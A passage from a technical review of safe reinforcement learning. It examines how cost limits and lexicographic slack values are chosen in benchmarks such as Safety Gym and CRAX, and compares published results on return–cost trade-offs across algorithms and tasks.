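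The difficulty of the task may explain the limit of 200. With a limit of 25, Ray and colleagues' PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned an average return of zero on the Doggo tasks. An agent that has learned nothing useful is a poor choice for showing how cost and the multiplier oscillate during training, and a looser limit may have given the robot room to learn. But this is a guess about why the limit was chosen. A limit of 200 would constrain nothing in Ji and colleagues' newer version of the task, where unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 189.

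A much smaller number comes with an actual argument. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, use 0.1 on six tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadrotor and driving in traffic. They want policies that incur no cost at all. In their view, a limit near zero on the episode total is a bad way to get them, because the agent often either stops improving or ends up over the limit. So they limit the discounted future cost, counted afresh from every state the agent visits:

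$$Q_C(s_t,a_t)\le 0.1\quad\text{at every step } t.$$

Here $Q_C$ is the expected discounted cost from the current step onwards, and each unsafe step costs 1. The choice of 0.1 rests on a short proof. If the expected cost at any step fewer than T steps ahead is more than ε, then $Q_C$ is more than εγ^T, because discounting multiplies that step's cost by at least γ^T. Keeping $Q_C$ at or below εγ^T therefore keeps the expected cost at each of those steps at or below ε. Zhang and colleagues conclude that 0.1 corresponds to a safe planning span of at least 100 steps.

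They also argue that such a small number doesn't make the agent timid. If a racing car can avoid an obstacle by slowing down 20 steps ahead, planning further ahead than that doesn't change the best way to drive. This is a good reason to choose a long span, but it doesn't show that the same span suits both a pole on a cart and a car in traffic.

The guarantee is also weaker than "safe planning span" suggests. The limit applies in every state, so it caps the chance of an unsafe step at 10%, which is still high for a single step. The proof gives a looser cap of about 27% for each of the next 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. Over a long run, the limit is much stricter than Safety Gym's. An agent with a constant risk of 0.001 per step just meets the limit, with a discounted future cost of 0.1. It averages one unsafe step in 1,000, while Safety Gym allows 25.

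Violation probabilities, such as the 0.001 per four seconds of driving in Peng and colleagues' stricter setting, are harder to compare with these limits. A policy that averages 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, the most a limit of 25 allows, could satisfy a violation probability of 0.05 per episode if those steps all fell in 5% of episodes or fewer. It could not satisfy 0.001 per episode, because even if every step in its unsafe episodes were unsafe, those episodes would make up 2.5% of the total.

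| Source | Limit | What it limits | Share of steps | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | 25 | Expected unsafe steps per episode | 2.5% | None |
| Stooke and colleagues, Doggo pressing buttons | 200 | Expected unsafe steps per episode | 20% | None in the caption |
| Ji and colleagues | 25 | Expected cost per episode | 2.5% of 1,000 steps | None |
| OmniSafe | 25 | Cost per episode, as an average or a ceiling | 2.5% of 1,000 steps | None |
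| Tomilin and colleagues | 25 | Expected cost per episode, graded on some tasks | 1.25% to 12.5% if each unsafe step costs 1 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 | Discounted future cost from every state | 0.1% at constant risk and γ = 0.99 | Planning span of at least 100 steps |

### How far these records can be trusted as a guide to practice

The table is good evidence that 25 became a convention, but not that many people independently judged it to be sensible. The papers behind the first two rows share an author, and the Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe rows come largely from one group, so all four rows may go back to a single decision in 2019.

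Published settings also don't show which values the researchers tried and rejected. Ray and colleagues say that they tuned the settings of each class of algorithm by hand until performance was reasonable, but they don't say whether they tried other cost limits. Readers therefore can't tell whether 25 was an arbitrary first choice or whether the researchers tried limits such as 5 and 10, found that the agents learned nothing, and settled on 25 because the algorithms of 2019 could manage it.

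Tomilin and colleagues are more open about their other settings. They report how return and cost change on three tasks when they vary the learning rate, the discount factor and several other settings one at a time. They treat the limit separately, as a requirement that users may want to change, and test values of 15 and 35 with a single algorithm. This separation is sensible, because tuning the limit to get a better score would change the problem being solved. But it also means that nobody has to justify the default limit, even when the other settings are carefully tuned.

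A limit given only as a number also doesn't show whether it includes a safety margin. Stooke and colleagues remark that in practice a constraint may already include one, in which case going slightly over the limit does little harm. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps, an algorithm that averages 30 would be fine if the true tolerance were 50, but unsafe if it were 25. None of the benchmarks with a limit of 25 specify a true tolerance.

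### What would count as a reason

The later benchmarks most likely inherited their limit. Ji and colleagues say that they inherit and expand the settings of some Safety Gym tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium as an inspiration. Neither group says that it also took the limit, but a coincidence seems unlikely. An inherited limit is only as well founded as the original, which had no stated basis.

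A designer could instead scale the limit to the difficulty of the task, as Stooke and colleagues may have done with Doggo. Tomilin and colleagues make their tasks harder in three steps, by adding hazards, lowering the ceiling or making the robot keep more feet off the ground, but they keep the limit at 25. A fixed limit is reasonable for testing algorithms because it puts them under more pressure as the tasks get harder. For deciding how much harm to allow, a limit that loosened with difficulty would be worse than a fixed one, because people near a robot gain nothing from its task being hard.

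The cost limit could also be set as a fraction of the cost that an unconstrained agent incurs. None of these researchers do this, but Tomilin and colleagues set speed thresholds in a similar way. In their running tasks, the speed above which a robot incurs cost is 100%, 75% or 50% of the speed that an unconstrained agent reaches. Setting the cost limit this way would require the same proportional reduction in every task. If the limit were a tenth of PPO's cost on the easiest level, every agent would have to cut that cost by 90%. The limit would then be about 10 for driving to goals, 115 for the running humanoid and 2 for the humanoid under the low ceiling. The drawback is that the limit would be higher in tasks where the unconstrained agent behaves more dangerously.

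The best reason for choosing a value would be physical, such as the number of knocks a gearbox survives or the chance that a contact injures someone. Zhang and colleagues' planning span comes closest, because the distance at which a car has to start braking depends on the car's physical properties. But the span determines how far ahead the agent should look, and the acceptable risk at each step has to be set some other way. In Safety Gym, a physical reason is hard to find even in principle, because the hazards are circles drawn on the ground and driving through one does the robot no damage that could be used to calculate a limit.

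## Experiments that vary the cost limit and map the trade-off

On some benchmark tasks, agents behave much the same with a cost limit of 10 or 40, so it matters little if a paper sets the limit at 25 without stating a basis. On other tasks, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 eliminates most of the agent's return.

The most thorough evidence comes from Spoor and colleagues (revised March 2026), who trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of the tasks, the simplest robot circles a point, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, robots ranging from a one-legged hopper to a four-legged "ant" run forward under a speed limit.

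### Building a return–cost frontier

Spoor and colleagues mapped each frontier by keeping the Lagrange multiplier λ constant throughout each training run instead of setting a cost limit. They used 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10, each about 1.2 times the one before. The agent mostly ignores cost at the lowest values, but cost dominates at the highest. At each value, they trained ten agents for 35 million steps, each from a different seed (a random starting point). They then averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training, plotted one against the other and smoothed the result.

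The eight frontiers took 2,000 runs, and another 480 runs compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task. All 2,480 runs took about 57,000 processor-core hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. A frontier for a single task takes 250 runs, or about 15 days on the same machine. A limit-conditioned policy, which takes the limit as an input, is one way to avoid training so many agents.

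In theory, the multiplier λ equals the slope of the curve, the extra return per unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues rescale the two training signals so that reward and cost influence training equally at λ = 1. This makes multipliers comparable between tasks, but they no longer equal the slope, so a λ of 2 doesn't mean two units of return per unsafe step. Even on this common scale, the multiplier that suited a limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 for pushing the box to 4.33 for pressing buttons.

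The curve's shape varies by task. For circling, Spoor and colleagues describe a curve that rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and gains little after that. For pressing buttons, the curve is close to a straight line. The hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again.

The hopper's curve would not steepen a second time if it were a true frontier, because choosing at random between a strict policy and a lax one before each episode could earn more reward than the flat stretch of the measured curve at the same average cost. However, the hopper would exceed the speed limit for much of every lax episode.

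### How much return a tighter limit costs

In the task of driving to goals, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 lowered the average return from 22.83 to 6.62 and the average cost from 25.52 to 9.06. These results used the ordinary update of λ, called the gradient update. The robot had 16.5 fewer unsafe steps and lost 16.2 units of return, or about one unit for each unsafe step avoided.

When the robot circles a point, the same change of limit, from 25 to 10, did not measurably reduce the return. The cost fell by about half, from 19.94 to 9.61, while the return went from 41.80 to 42.43. This small rise is not meaningful, since the standard deviation of the return at the looser limit was 10.25.

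With a fixed multiplier, agents on the circling task averaged a return of 45.16 at a cost of 4.75. This result fits poorly with a trade-off curve that is steep below a cost of 20, and the steep part probably starts well below that. Spoor and colleagues attribute small gaps between these results and their curves to smoothing. A designer who took the limit from the smoothed curve might allow 20 unsafe steps when five would have been enough.

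Under the gradient update, raising the limit on speeding cost from 25 to 400 in the running tasks barely changed the hopper's return, which went from 1,682.5 to 1,682.9. The ant's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727. A looser limit can't lower the best attainable return, so that drop must come from the training. The two-legged walker's return rose from 3,128 to 3,400, but more return was available than the gradient update found. A fixed multiplier reached 4,334 at a cost of 410, slightly over the limit.

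Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, mainly studied how to learn a safety constraint from judgements about which of two runs is safer. In their main experiments, they set the cost limit separately for each task, with higher limits for harder navigation tasks. They then repeated the experiments with a limit of 20 for every task. The returns below are for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which had access to the true cost.

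| Task | Task-specific limit | Return at that limit | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d, running | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid, running | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Pushing a box | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Returns on the last two tasks fell by 62% and 71%, not to near zero as Li and colleagues say. The agent still met the cost limit of 20 on both tasks, with average costs of 19.82 and 18.50, though its returns were low. This counts against their argument that a tight uniform limit makes complex tasks infeasible. Their claim that a test with such a limit can't separate good algorithms from bad ones is better supported, since three of the four methods they compared on the pushing task scored between 1.77 and 1.90.

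In the running tasks, raising the cost limit from 5 to 20 increased the return by at most 7%, so a designer who cared at all about speeding would choose 5.

The driving task had a limit of 20 in both sets of experiments. On this task, PPO with a multiplier had a return of 23.50 at a cost of 20.70. If Li and colleagues used the same version of the task as Spoor and colleagues, almost all the return lost as the limit drops from 25 to 10 is lost below 20. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different software and network sizes.

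Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit in smaller steps on CRAX, training PPO with a Lagrange multiplier at limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agent adapted to the new limit on every task, and tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. The theory predicts this shape for a true frontier, but part of the difference may arise because a limit of 25 already has no effect on the two easy tasks, so raising it to 35 could hardly help there.

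A limit that is 10 too low loses more return than one that is 10 too high gains, but this comparison leaves out the ten extra unsafe steps that the higher limit allows. Preventing such steps is the reason for having a limit, so the asymmetry in return alone doesn't justify erring on the high side when a designer is unsure of the right limit.

### Starting from a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared cost limits of 0 and 15, using four existing algorithms and five seeds. Two, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, use a multiplier. The other two, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and C-TRPO, are designed to keep each update within the limit and switch to reducing only the cost when the policy exceeds it.

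They report the safety probability, which is the fraction of episodes without any unsafe event, and a "safe reward", which is the average return after counting every episode with a violation as zero. These are the results for a car driving in circles:

| Algorithm | Safety probability, limit 0 | Safety probability, limit 15 | Safe reward, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 | 0.44 | 11 | 6.8 |
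| RCPO | 0.90 | 0.61 | 10 | 9.4 |
| CPO | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 8.3 |
| C-TRPO | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 11 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on easier tasks such as this one, the looser limit made agents much less safe without substantially improving reward. This holds for the first two algorithms, but the safe reward rose almost ninefold for CPO and about twentyfold for C-TRPO. In videos of CPO and C-TRPO policies trained with a limit of 0, the car moves back and forth near the centre instead of circling. A limit of 15 apparently enabled the car to do its task, but it also led to violations in 31% to 46% of episodes.

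The results for a swimming robot with a speed limit are starker. The safety probability ranged from 0.33 to 0.99 across the four algorithms at a cost limit of 0, but was below 0.01 for all of them at a cost limit of 15. An average cost of 15 allows some speeding in every episode, and the agents sped in almost every one. Those episodes counted as zero in the safe reward, so it was also close to zero and can't show whether the robots swam faster.

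On the harder tasks of pushing a box and driving to goals, most algorithms' safe reward rose from negative to slightly positive. RCPO's safe reward for driving to goals rose from about zero to 1.0, while its safety probability fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning needs about 17 units of cost on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 for pushing and well under 1 for circling or running. They say these figures also depend on the algorithm and network size.

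SB-TRPO has no cost limit, only a safety bias β, which sets the fraction of the possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. β affected the final result in the experiments, though not in the idealised theory. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 moved the agents along a nearly straight line from higher reward to higher safety probability, so in practice β controls the trade-off much as a cost limit does.

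Some of Wagner and colleagues' own results suggest that SB-TRPO is sensitive to β, although they say it is not overly so and use 0.75 on all seven tasks. One version of SB-TRPO uses a critic, a second network that estimates future return and cost. When that version drove a car to goals, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the safety probability from 0.40 to 0.62 and cut the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. The version without a critic, at β = 0.75, had a safety probability of 0.66 and a safe reward of 1.4. A published β is therefore hard to carry over even between two versions of one algorithm. About a third of the episodes in the driving tasks still contained a violation, although the target was zero.

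### The best method changes with the limit

The cost limit also affects which algorithm looks best. Spoor and colleagues compared a fixed multiplier with the gradient update and with the PID update, a feedback controller from Stooke and colleagues. For the fixed multiplier, they used the value from their sweep at which the average cost crossed the limit. The PID update adds an immediate response to the current excess cost to the gradient update. It can also respond to rising cost, but Spoor and colleagues switched that part off.

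The table gives the method with the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit. The last column lists the limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests.

| Task | Best at the stricter limit | Best at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | Fixed (10) | PID (25) | 20, 150 |
| Driving to goals | Gradient (10) | None met it (25) | 15, 40 |
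| Pressing buttons | Gradient (10) | PID (25) | 50, 150 |
| Pushing a box | Gradient (10) | PID (25) | 10, 50 |
| Hopper, running | Gradient (25) | PID (400) | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, running | Gradient (25) | Gradient (400) | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah, running | PID (25) | Fixed (400) | 5, 400 |
| Ant, running | PID (25) | Gradient (400) | 5, 400 |

The best method changed with the limit in six of the eight tasks, and only the walker had the same best method twice. Other seeds might reverse some of these results because the margins are narrow. For example, at a limit of 10 on the circling task, the three returns lie within about two units of each other, with standard deviations of three to five. In the task where the robot drove to goals, two methods failed at a limit of 25 because they exceeded it by about half an unsafe step.

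Other differences are too large to be noise. At a limit of 10 on the driving task, the PID update had a return of 22.34, more than three times that of the gradient update, but its cost was 27.47 and had hardly responded to the limit. Ranking the methods by return alone would therefore favor the PID update, even though it exceeded the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, so this is weak evidence against PID control in general.

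The fixed multiplier often kept the average cost far below the limit. In the four running tasks, the average was between 0.5 and 6.3, against a limit of 25. Small errors in λ can evidently cause large errors in cost, so reading a multiplier off a smoothed curve is an unreliable way to hit a chosen limit.

For each task, Spoor and colleagues recommend at least one limit from a steep part of the curve and one from a flatter part. The usual limit of 25 isn't among them. The recommended limits are meant to constrain algorithms to different degrees. Neither the usual 25 nor a limit of 400 speeding steps is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

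*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses "steep" differently, for how sharply the cost changes when training alters the policy's parameters. Where the constraint is steep in this sense, the multiplier's late response can make training overshoot. To counter this, CSPO adds a correction that is gentler where the constraint is steep and stronger where it is flat. A task could have a flat return–cost frontier and still be hard to train near its limit. Spoor and colleagues likewise warn that a steep part of their frontier isn't necessarily harder to learn.

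### Choosing a point on the curve

A designer can use a frontier to discard every policy that lies below it, but not to rank the policies on it, because moving along the curve always improves one objective and worsens the other.

These experiments come closest to determining the right limit where the trade-off curve is flat. If tightening the limit from 25 to 10 loses no measurable return, as with the circling robot, anyone who places any value on avoiding unsafe steps should tighten it. Where the curve is steep, the designer has to decide how much return to give up for each unsafe step avoided. The driving robot loses about one unit of return per unsafe step avoided, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the unsafe steps do to people or equipment.

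Designers may also look for a bend, where the curve turns from steep to flat. This is reasonable when the bend is sharp, but the button task has no clear bend and the hopper's curve changes slope twice. On a smooth curve, the position of the bend can depend on the range of costs plotted. A common way to find the bend is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and take the point where the curve is furthest above it. Suppose the return is 10 times the square root of the cost. If the plot runs from a cost of 0 to 100, that point is at 25. If it runs to 400, the point is at 100. Training a few more agents that incur higher costs could therefore lead the designer to permit four times as much harm.

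An exchange rate between return and safety, set outside the experiment, determines which point to choose. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot would give up 4 units of return to prevent one unsafe step. Moving from route A to B gains 5 units per additional unsafe step, and moving from B to C gains only 3, so the robot takes B. The rate for gearbox wear might come from repair bills, but somebody has to put a value on injuries and defend it.

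A designer with an exchange rate could skip mapping the frontier, subtract 4 from the reward for each unsafe step and train once. The frontier is still a useful check, because people are often poor at stating an exchange rate in the abstract. They may reject the policy that results from their stated rate once they see that it hits something 25 times per episode.

### One trained agent is not the average

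The published curves average over several seeds, so they can hide individual agents that exceed the limit, and a designer deploys only one agent. With a limit of 400, the HalfCheetah agents trained with a fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284, so the method counts as meeting the limit. But the standard deviation was 428, and since costs can't be negative, a standard deviation that large means some runs went over 400.

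To find out how many seeds a reliable comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm 20 times on the easiest level of each task. With two seeds, the margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) averaged about 90% of the mean. It was 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and shrank slowly after that. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were. Li and colleagues used five seeds in their main experiments, as did Wagner and colleagues, so small differences between cost limits in their results may be due to chance.

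Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train to a stricter limit than they need, so that an individual run is more likely to comply. They didn't test this, but their results allow a rough estimate of how much return it would sacrifice. On the button task with a limit of 25, the PID update had an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39. If costs are normally distributed across runs, nearly half the runs exceed 25. To reduce that to 5% with the same spread, the average cost would have to be about 11. At a limit of 10, the PID update had an average return of 3.83 at a cost of 15.56, and the gradient update had 0.47 at a cost of 7.78. An average cost of 11 would probably give a return between those two, compared with 5.41 for the PID update at a limit of 25.

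The margin can be much smaller when cost varies little between runs. On the driving task, the gradient update's cost had a standard deviation of 0.56 at a limit of 25, so training to a limit of 23.5 would probably be enough.

It may take even less compute to train several agents with the real cost limit, measure each agent's cost and discard those that exceed the limit. The lowest measured cost will be partly due to luck, so that agent needs a second test on new episodes.

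Li and colleagues trained agents to stricter cost limits to correct a systematic error. One of their comparison methods learns the cost from judgements about pairs of runs, and it underestimates the true cost. On the driving task, its agents had an average true cost of 26.97, above the limit of 20. Training to limits of 18, 15 or 10 reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance of return and safety than their own method, which had a return of 23.41 at a cost of 18.50. They also point out that when a constraint comes only from people's judgements, the designer may have no explicit limit to tighten.

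### The curve depends on the algorithm

A measured frontier shows what one algorithm achieved with one set of training settings. Nearly all of Spoor and colleagues' results use PPO. They also mapped the circling task with SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and got a different, less favourable curve, though they used only 15 multipliers and five seeds.

In CRAX, neither SAC nor PPO was better on every task. With a cost limit of 25 and a multiplier, SAC had a return of 4,988 on the task where a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, while PPO had 2,719. PPO had higher returns on driving to goals and running with the ant. SAC's costs on those two tasks were only 5.4 and 0.4, far below the limit, so raising its limit might have changed nothing.

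Ordinary training settings can matter more than the cost limit. PPO has a clipping parameter that restricts how far a single update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on their box-pushing task and kept the cost limit the same, the returns of three safe algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The costs of two of the three stayed close to the limit across most of the settings they tried. A designer who saw only the original results might have concluded that the limit was too strict for the robot to push boxes well, and loosened it.

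## Experiments that vary slack in lexicographic learning

A cost limit applies to the total cost of an episode, but a lexicographic learner usually applies its slack to one decision at a time. Changing the slack changes which actions the agent may consider in every state, so the effect on total cost is hard to predict without an experiment.

### How the agent filters actions

The agent that Skalse and colleagues describe keeps a separate set of estimated action values for each objective. To choose an action, it finds the best value on the first objective among the actions available in the current state, and discards every action more than τ below that. It repeats this for each remaining objective, using only the actions that are left, then picks at random from those that pass every filter. With a small probability, it skips the filters and tries any action, so that it keeps exploring.

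Suppose the delivery robot is at the gate of a crowded yard and ranks safety first, delivery second and battery life third. The safety value is minus the expected number of future unsafe steps.

| Action | Safety | Delivery | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.20 | 2.00 | 9 |
| Go round | −0.22 | 9.00 | 4 |
| Cross slowly | −0.28 | 9.05 | 6 |
| Cross quickly | −0.60 | 12.00 | 5 |

With τ = 0, the robot waits at the gate. With τ = 0.05, the safety filter keeps only actions that score −0.25 or better, which are waiting and going round. The robot goes round because that is far better for delivery. With τ = 0.1, crossing slowly also passes the safety filter. Its delivery value is within 0.1 of the value for going round, so both pass the second filter, and the robot crosses slowly because that uses less battery. With τ = 0.5, every action passes the safety filter and the robot crosses quickly.

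In this state, any slack from 0.08 to just under 0.4 gives the same action, and at 0.4 the expected number of unsafe steps more than doubles. The gaps differ between states, so an average over a whole episode can change smoothly even though each decision changes abruptly.

Slack also affects what the agent learns. In the version based on Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values, the delivery estimate counts only later actions that pass the safety filter, so a looser slack can raise it. The safety estimate, however, is correct only if the agent takes the safest action at every later step, and an agent with slack often won't. The safety estimate of −0.28 for crossing slowly is then too optimistic, which is how small losses can add up to the earlier bound of τ/(1 − γ).

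### Raising the slack in CartSafe

Skalse and colleagues tested how slack affects performance on CartSafe, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The agent earns more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. They trained LDQN, a neural-network version of the filtering agent, with slacks of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They report that slack affected performance but that the impact was "fairly gradual". They plot the results but give no numbers for return or cost in the text, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the results for cost limits.

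The sweep also skips the range they used elsewhere. In their main CartSafe experiment, the slack was 0.1% of the best action's value. That would be 0.01 if the best expected cost were 10, the limit they gave to a competing algorithm. The smallest nonzero slack in the sweep is 20 times as large, or 200 times if the sweep's numbers are fractions of the best value instead of fixed amounts. The sweep therefore suggests that a slack far above the usual setting does no sudden damage on this task, but it can't show whether 0.01 works better than 0.001 or 0.1.

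A gradual effect is also less surprising in CartSafe than in most tasks, because safety and reward barely conflict there. Skalse and colleagues note that some policies earn high reward without ever leaving the safe region. The agent therefore has little to gain by using its slack. Even with the 0.1% slack, LDQN sometimes left the safe region, probably because its value estimates were imperfect.

Their GridNav task has a much clearer conflict. The agent must cross a large grid to a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, with a 10% chance of moving in a random direction on each step. LDQN, with a slack of 5% of the best value, was the safest algorithm but earned no reward because it mostly stayed near the start. Two other lexicographic agents, which use Lagrange multipliers instead of the filter, mostly reached the goal and were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms.

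LDQN may have stayed put because its slack was proportional to the expected cost. If an agent near the start can expect almost no cost, a slack of 5% of that cost is close to zero, and any move towards the unsafe squares fails the filter. Varying the slack in GridNav could have tested this and would have been more informative than varying it in CartSafe.

In a third task, a car must cross a junction in dense traffic, with a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic agents still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, which is fair if the designer mainly wants the car to arrive. If the designer put safety first, the agent failed at its most important objective. When an agent can't tell which actions are safer, their estimated safety values may all fall within the slack,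 and the agent then chooses among them by the lower-priority objective. A designer could guard against this by setting an absolute limit on the collision rate and not deploying a policy that exceeds it.

### Mazes where no slack works

Tercan and Prabhu show with simple algebra that some sensible behaviour cannot be achieved with any slack value. In one small maze, the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid a bad tile on the direct route. The direct route takes two steps and the detour takes four. The agent receives a reward only at the goal, and discounting makes a later arrival worth less.

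If the goal is worth 100 and γ = 0.99, starting the detour lowers the value of the first objective by 1.97, so the slack must be at least 1.97 for the agent to take it. But that much slack also lets the agent walk into the wall when it is one step from the goal, which delays arrival by one step and lowers the value by only 1. The second objective doesn't rule this out, because standing against the wall touches no bad tiles, so the agent may never arrive. To forbid it, the slack would have to be below 1. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that both requirements can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, whereas designers usually set it close to 1.

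Other forms of tolerance fail in the same maze. A proportional slack that permits a detour of a given length permits it again at every later step, so the agent can keep putting off reaching the goal. An absolute threshold equal to the goal's full value can be met only on the last step. On every earlier step, the agent treats the first objective as unmet and ignores the bad tile.

Their second maze has four rows of bad tiles between the start and the goal. Two rows carry a penalty of 5 and two carry a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A user might reasonably want the agent to go around the worse rows and straight through the others. With the same numbers as before, the detour around the last row, which has a penalty of 5, lowers the first objective by 1.97. The detour around the milder row before it lowers the objective by about 1.93, because the goal is further away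 and discounting shrinks the difference. Any slack that permits the detour around the last row therefore also permits the detour around the milder one.

The slack limits how much of the first objective the agent can give up at each decision, regardless of how much it gains on the second. A designer who wants to accept a loss only when the gain is large enough needs an exchange rate between the two objectives, or a slack that differs between states.

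In these mazes, reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad tiles second, the reverse of the usual order in safe reinforcement learning. In either order, the problem is that the agent checks each decision as if it will behave perfectly on the first objective afterwards, but then uses the slack again at the next decision.

Tercan and Prabhu tried to correct this with SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, but the policy kept oscillating. Skalse and colleagues prove that SARSA converges, but only when the slack is too small to permit any real trade between objectives. Tercan and Prabhu also tried giving the second objective its own tolerance, then returning to the first objective to choose among the remaining actions. Success was highly sensitive to the two tolerances, whereas the effect in CartSafe was gradual. They report this as a general finding, without success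 rates for different settings, so it is also weak evidence about the size of the effect.

Their eventual solution keeps absolute thresholds but drops action values and adjusts the policy directly. Once an objective has reached its threshold, later updates must move in a direction unlikely to lower it, and an angle Δ sets how conservative those updates are. When avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, compared with 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first. The method removes one difficulty with slack but adds Δ as a parameter to tune, and performance was sensitive to Δ on a larger task with six objectives.

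### Rules for setting the slack

The simplest rule is to set the slack to a small constant, as in the CartSafe sweep. The designer needs to know the scale of the values to choose this constant, since a slack of 0.1 is large if the best and worst actions differ in value by 0.2 and negligible if they differ by 1,000.

A proportional slack adapts to the scale. Skalse and colleagues write it as

$$\tau=\sigma\,\bigl|\max_{a}Q_i(s,a)\bigr|,$$

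where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action a on objective i, the maximum covers the actions still in play, and σ is a fraction that the designer chooses. The absolute value keeps the slack positive when the objective is a cost and all the values are negative. They used σ = 0.05 in GridNav and the traffic task, 0.01 in an experiment on randomly generated problems and 0.001 in CartSafe. They list these among their training settings and don't explain the fiftyfold range.

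Slack proportional to the expected safety cost is most permissive in the most dangerous states. With σ = 0.05, a robot whose best action has an expected cost of 0.2 may add 0.01, while one whose best action has an expected cost of 20 may add 1, or a whole unsafe step. A designer could avoid this by making the slack a fraction of the difference in expected cost between the best and worst actions, or by capping it.

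Skalse and colleagues also suggest rounding the values and treating equal results as ties. Rounding to one decimal place makes 4.96 and 5.04 equal but separates 4.94 from 4.96, so the amount the agent can give up depends on where the values fall relative to the rounding boundaries.

In their methods with Lagrange multipliers, the slack decays during training, and the theory requires it to shrink faster than the slowest learning rate. A slack that ends at zero can help training, but it doesn't represent how much safety the designer is willing to give up.

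When there are many objectives, the number of tolerances quickly becomes too large to set by hand. Tercan and Prabhu mention a heuristic from Hayes, Howley and Mannion (2020) that addresses this by setting thresholds dynamically in a setting with several agents. This may save work, but a designer using it should check what losses the automatic thresholds permit on the safety objective.

Slack can also depend on circumstances. In an example from Wray and colleagues, a manufacturer might put quality first at a critical stage and allow no slack on it. At a less important stage, it might put cost first and allow some slack on it to improve time and quality. Varying slack this way is closer to how people set tolerances than using a single value for every state. It would also address the problem with the four rows of tiles if the designer could say in advance which states matter most.

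### Slack measured in travel time

Slack is easier to judge when the objective has a familiar unit. In the driving problem that Wray and Zilberstein study, the first objective is to minimise travel time, and the second is for the car to drive itself more when the driver is tired. The slack on the first objective is extra travel time, so a passenger could say whether an extra minute is acceptable.

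The problem uses real road maps of 10 major cities. The car chooses a road at each junction and can drive itself only where the speed limit is above 30 miles per hour. An attentive driver has a 0.1 probability of becoming tired at each step. The example policies for Boston compare the car's routes when the estimated chance that the driver is tired is 20% and when it is 80%. This comparison shows how the route depends on the driver's condition, not how it depends on the slack.

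The second objective may hardly matter under the guaranteed rule for dividing a total slack among decisions. A passenger can understand a total slack of one minute, but at γ = 0.99 the car applies it as 0.6 seconds per junction. Turning off towards a main road could easily exceed that limit at the junction where the car turns, even if it adds only 20 seconds to the whole journey. A designer who relaxes the rule should measure how much travel time the resulting policy adds.

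### Tolerances in two methods from 2026

Recent lexicographic methods handle larger problems, but there is still little evidence on their tolerances. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the agent never has to make mistakes while learning. Training first reduces the cost, or several costs in order of priority, and then increases the reward. Each cost has a fixed limit, and any policy under it counts as safe enough. The method has no slack in the sense of a permitted loss from the best attainable value.

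The point from which slack is measured affects which policy looks best. On a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, LexiSafe earned a normalised return of 0.70 and used half of the permitted cost. A competing method, LSPC-O, earned 0.69 and used none of it. Yang and colleagues count both as safe and mark both as high performers. If slack were measured from the best attainable cost, any slack smaller than half the limit would exclude LexiSafe's policy. Someone who puts safety first would probably also prefer LSPC-O here, because LexiSafe's return is only 0.01 higher.

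In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues trained LexiSafe with a crash cost and a speed cost, ranking each first in turn. In both orders, training brought the first cost under its limit, then the second, and then raised the reward while both costs stayed within their limits. They don't state the two limits or vary them, but they varied the crash weight in a comparison method that subtracts weighted costs from the reward. With the speed weight at 1, none of the crash weights (10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000) gave a satisfactory policy.

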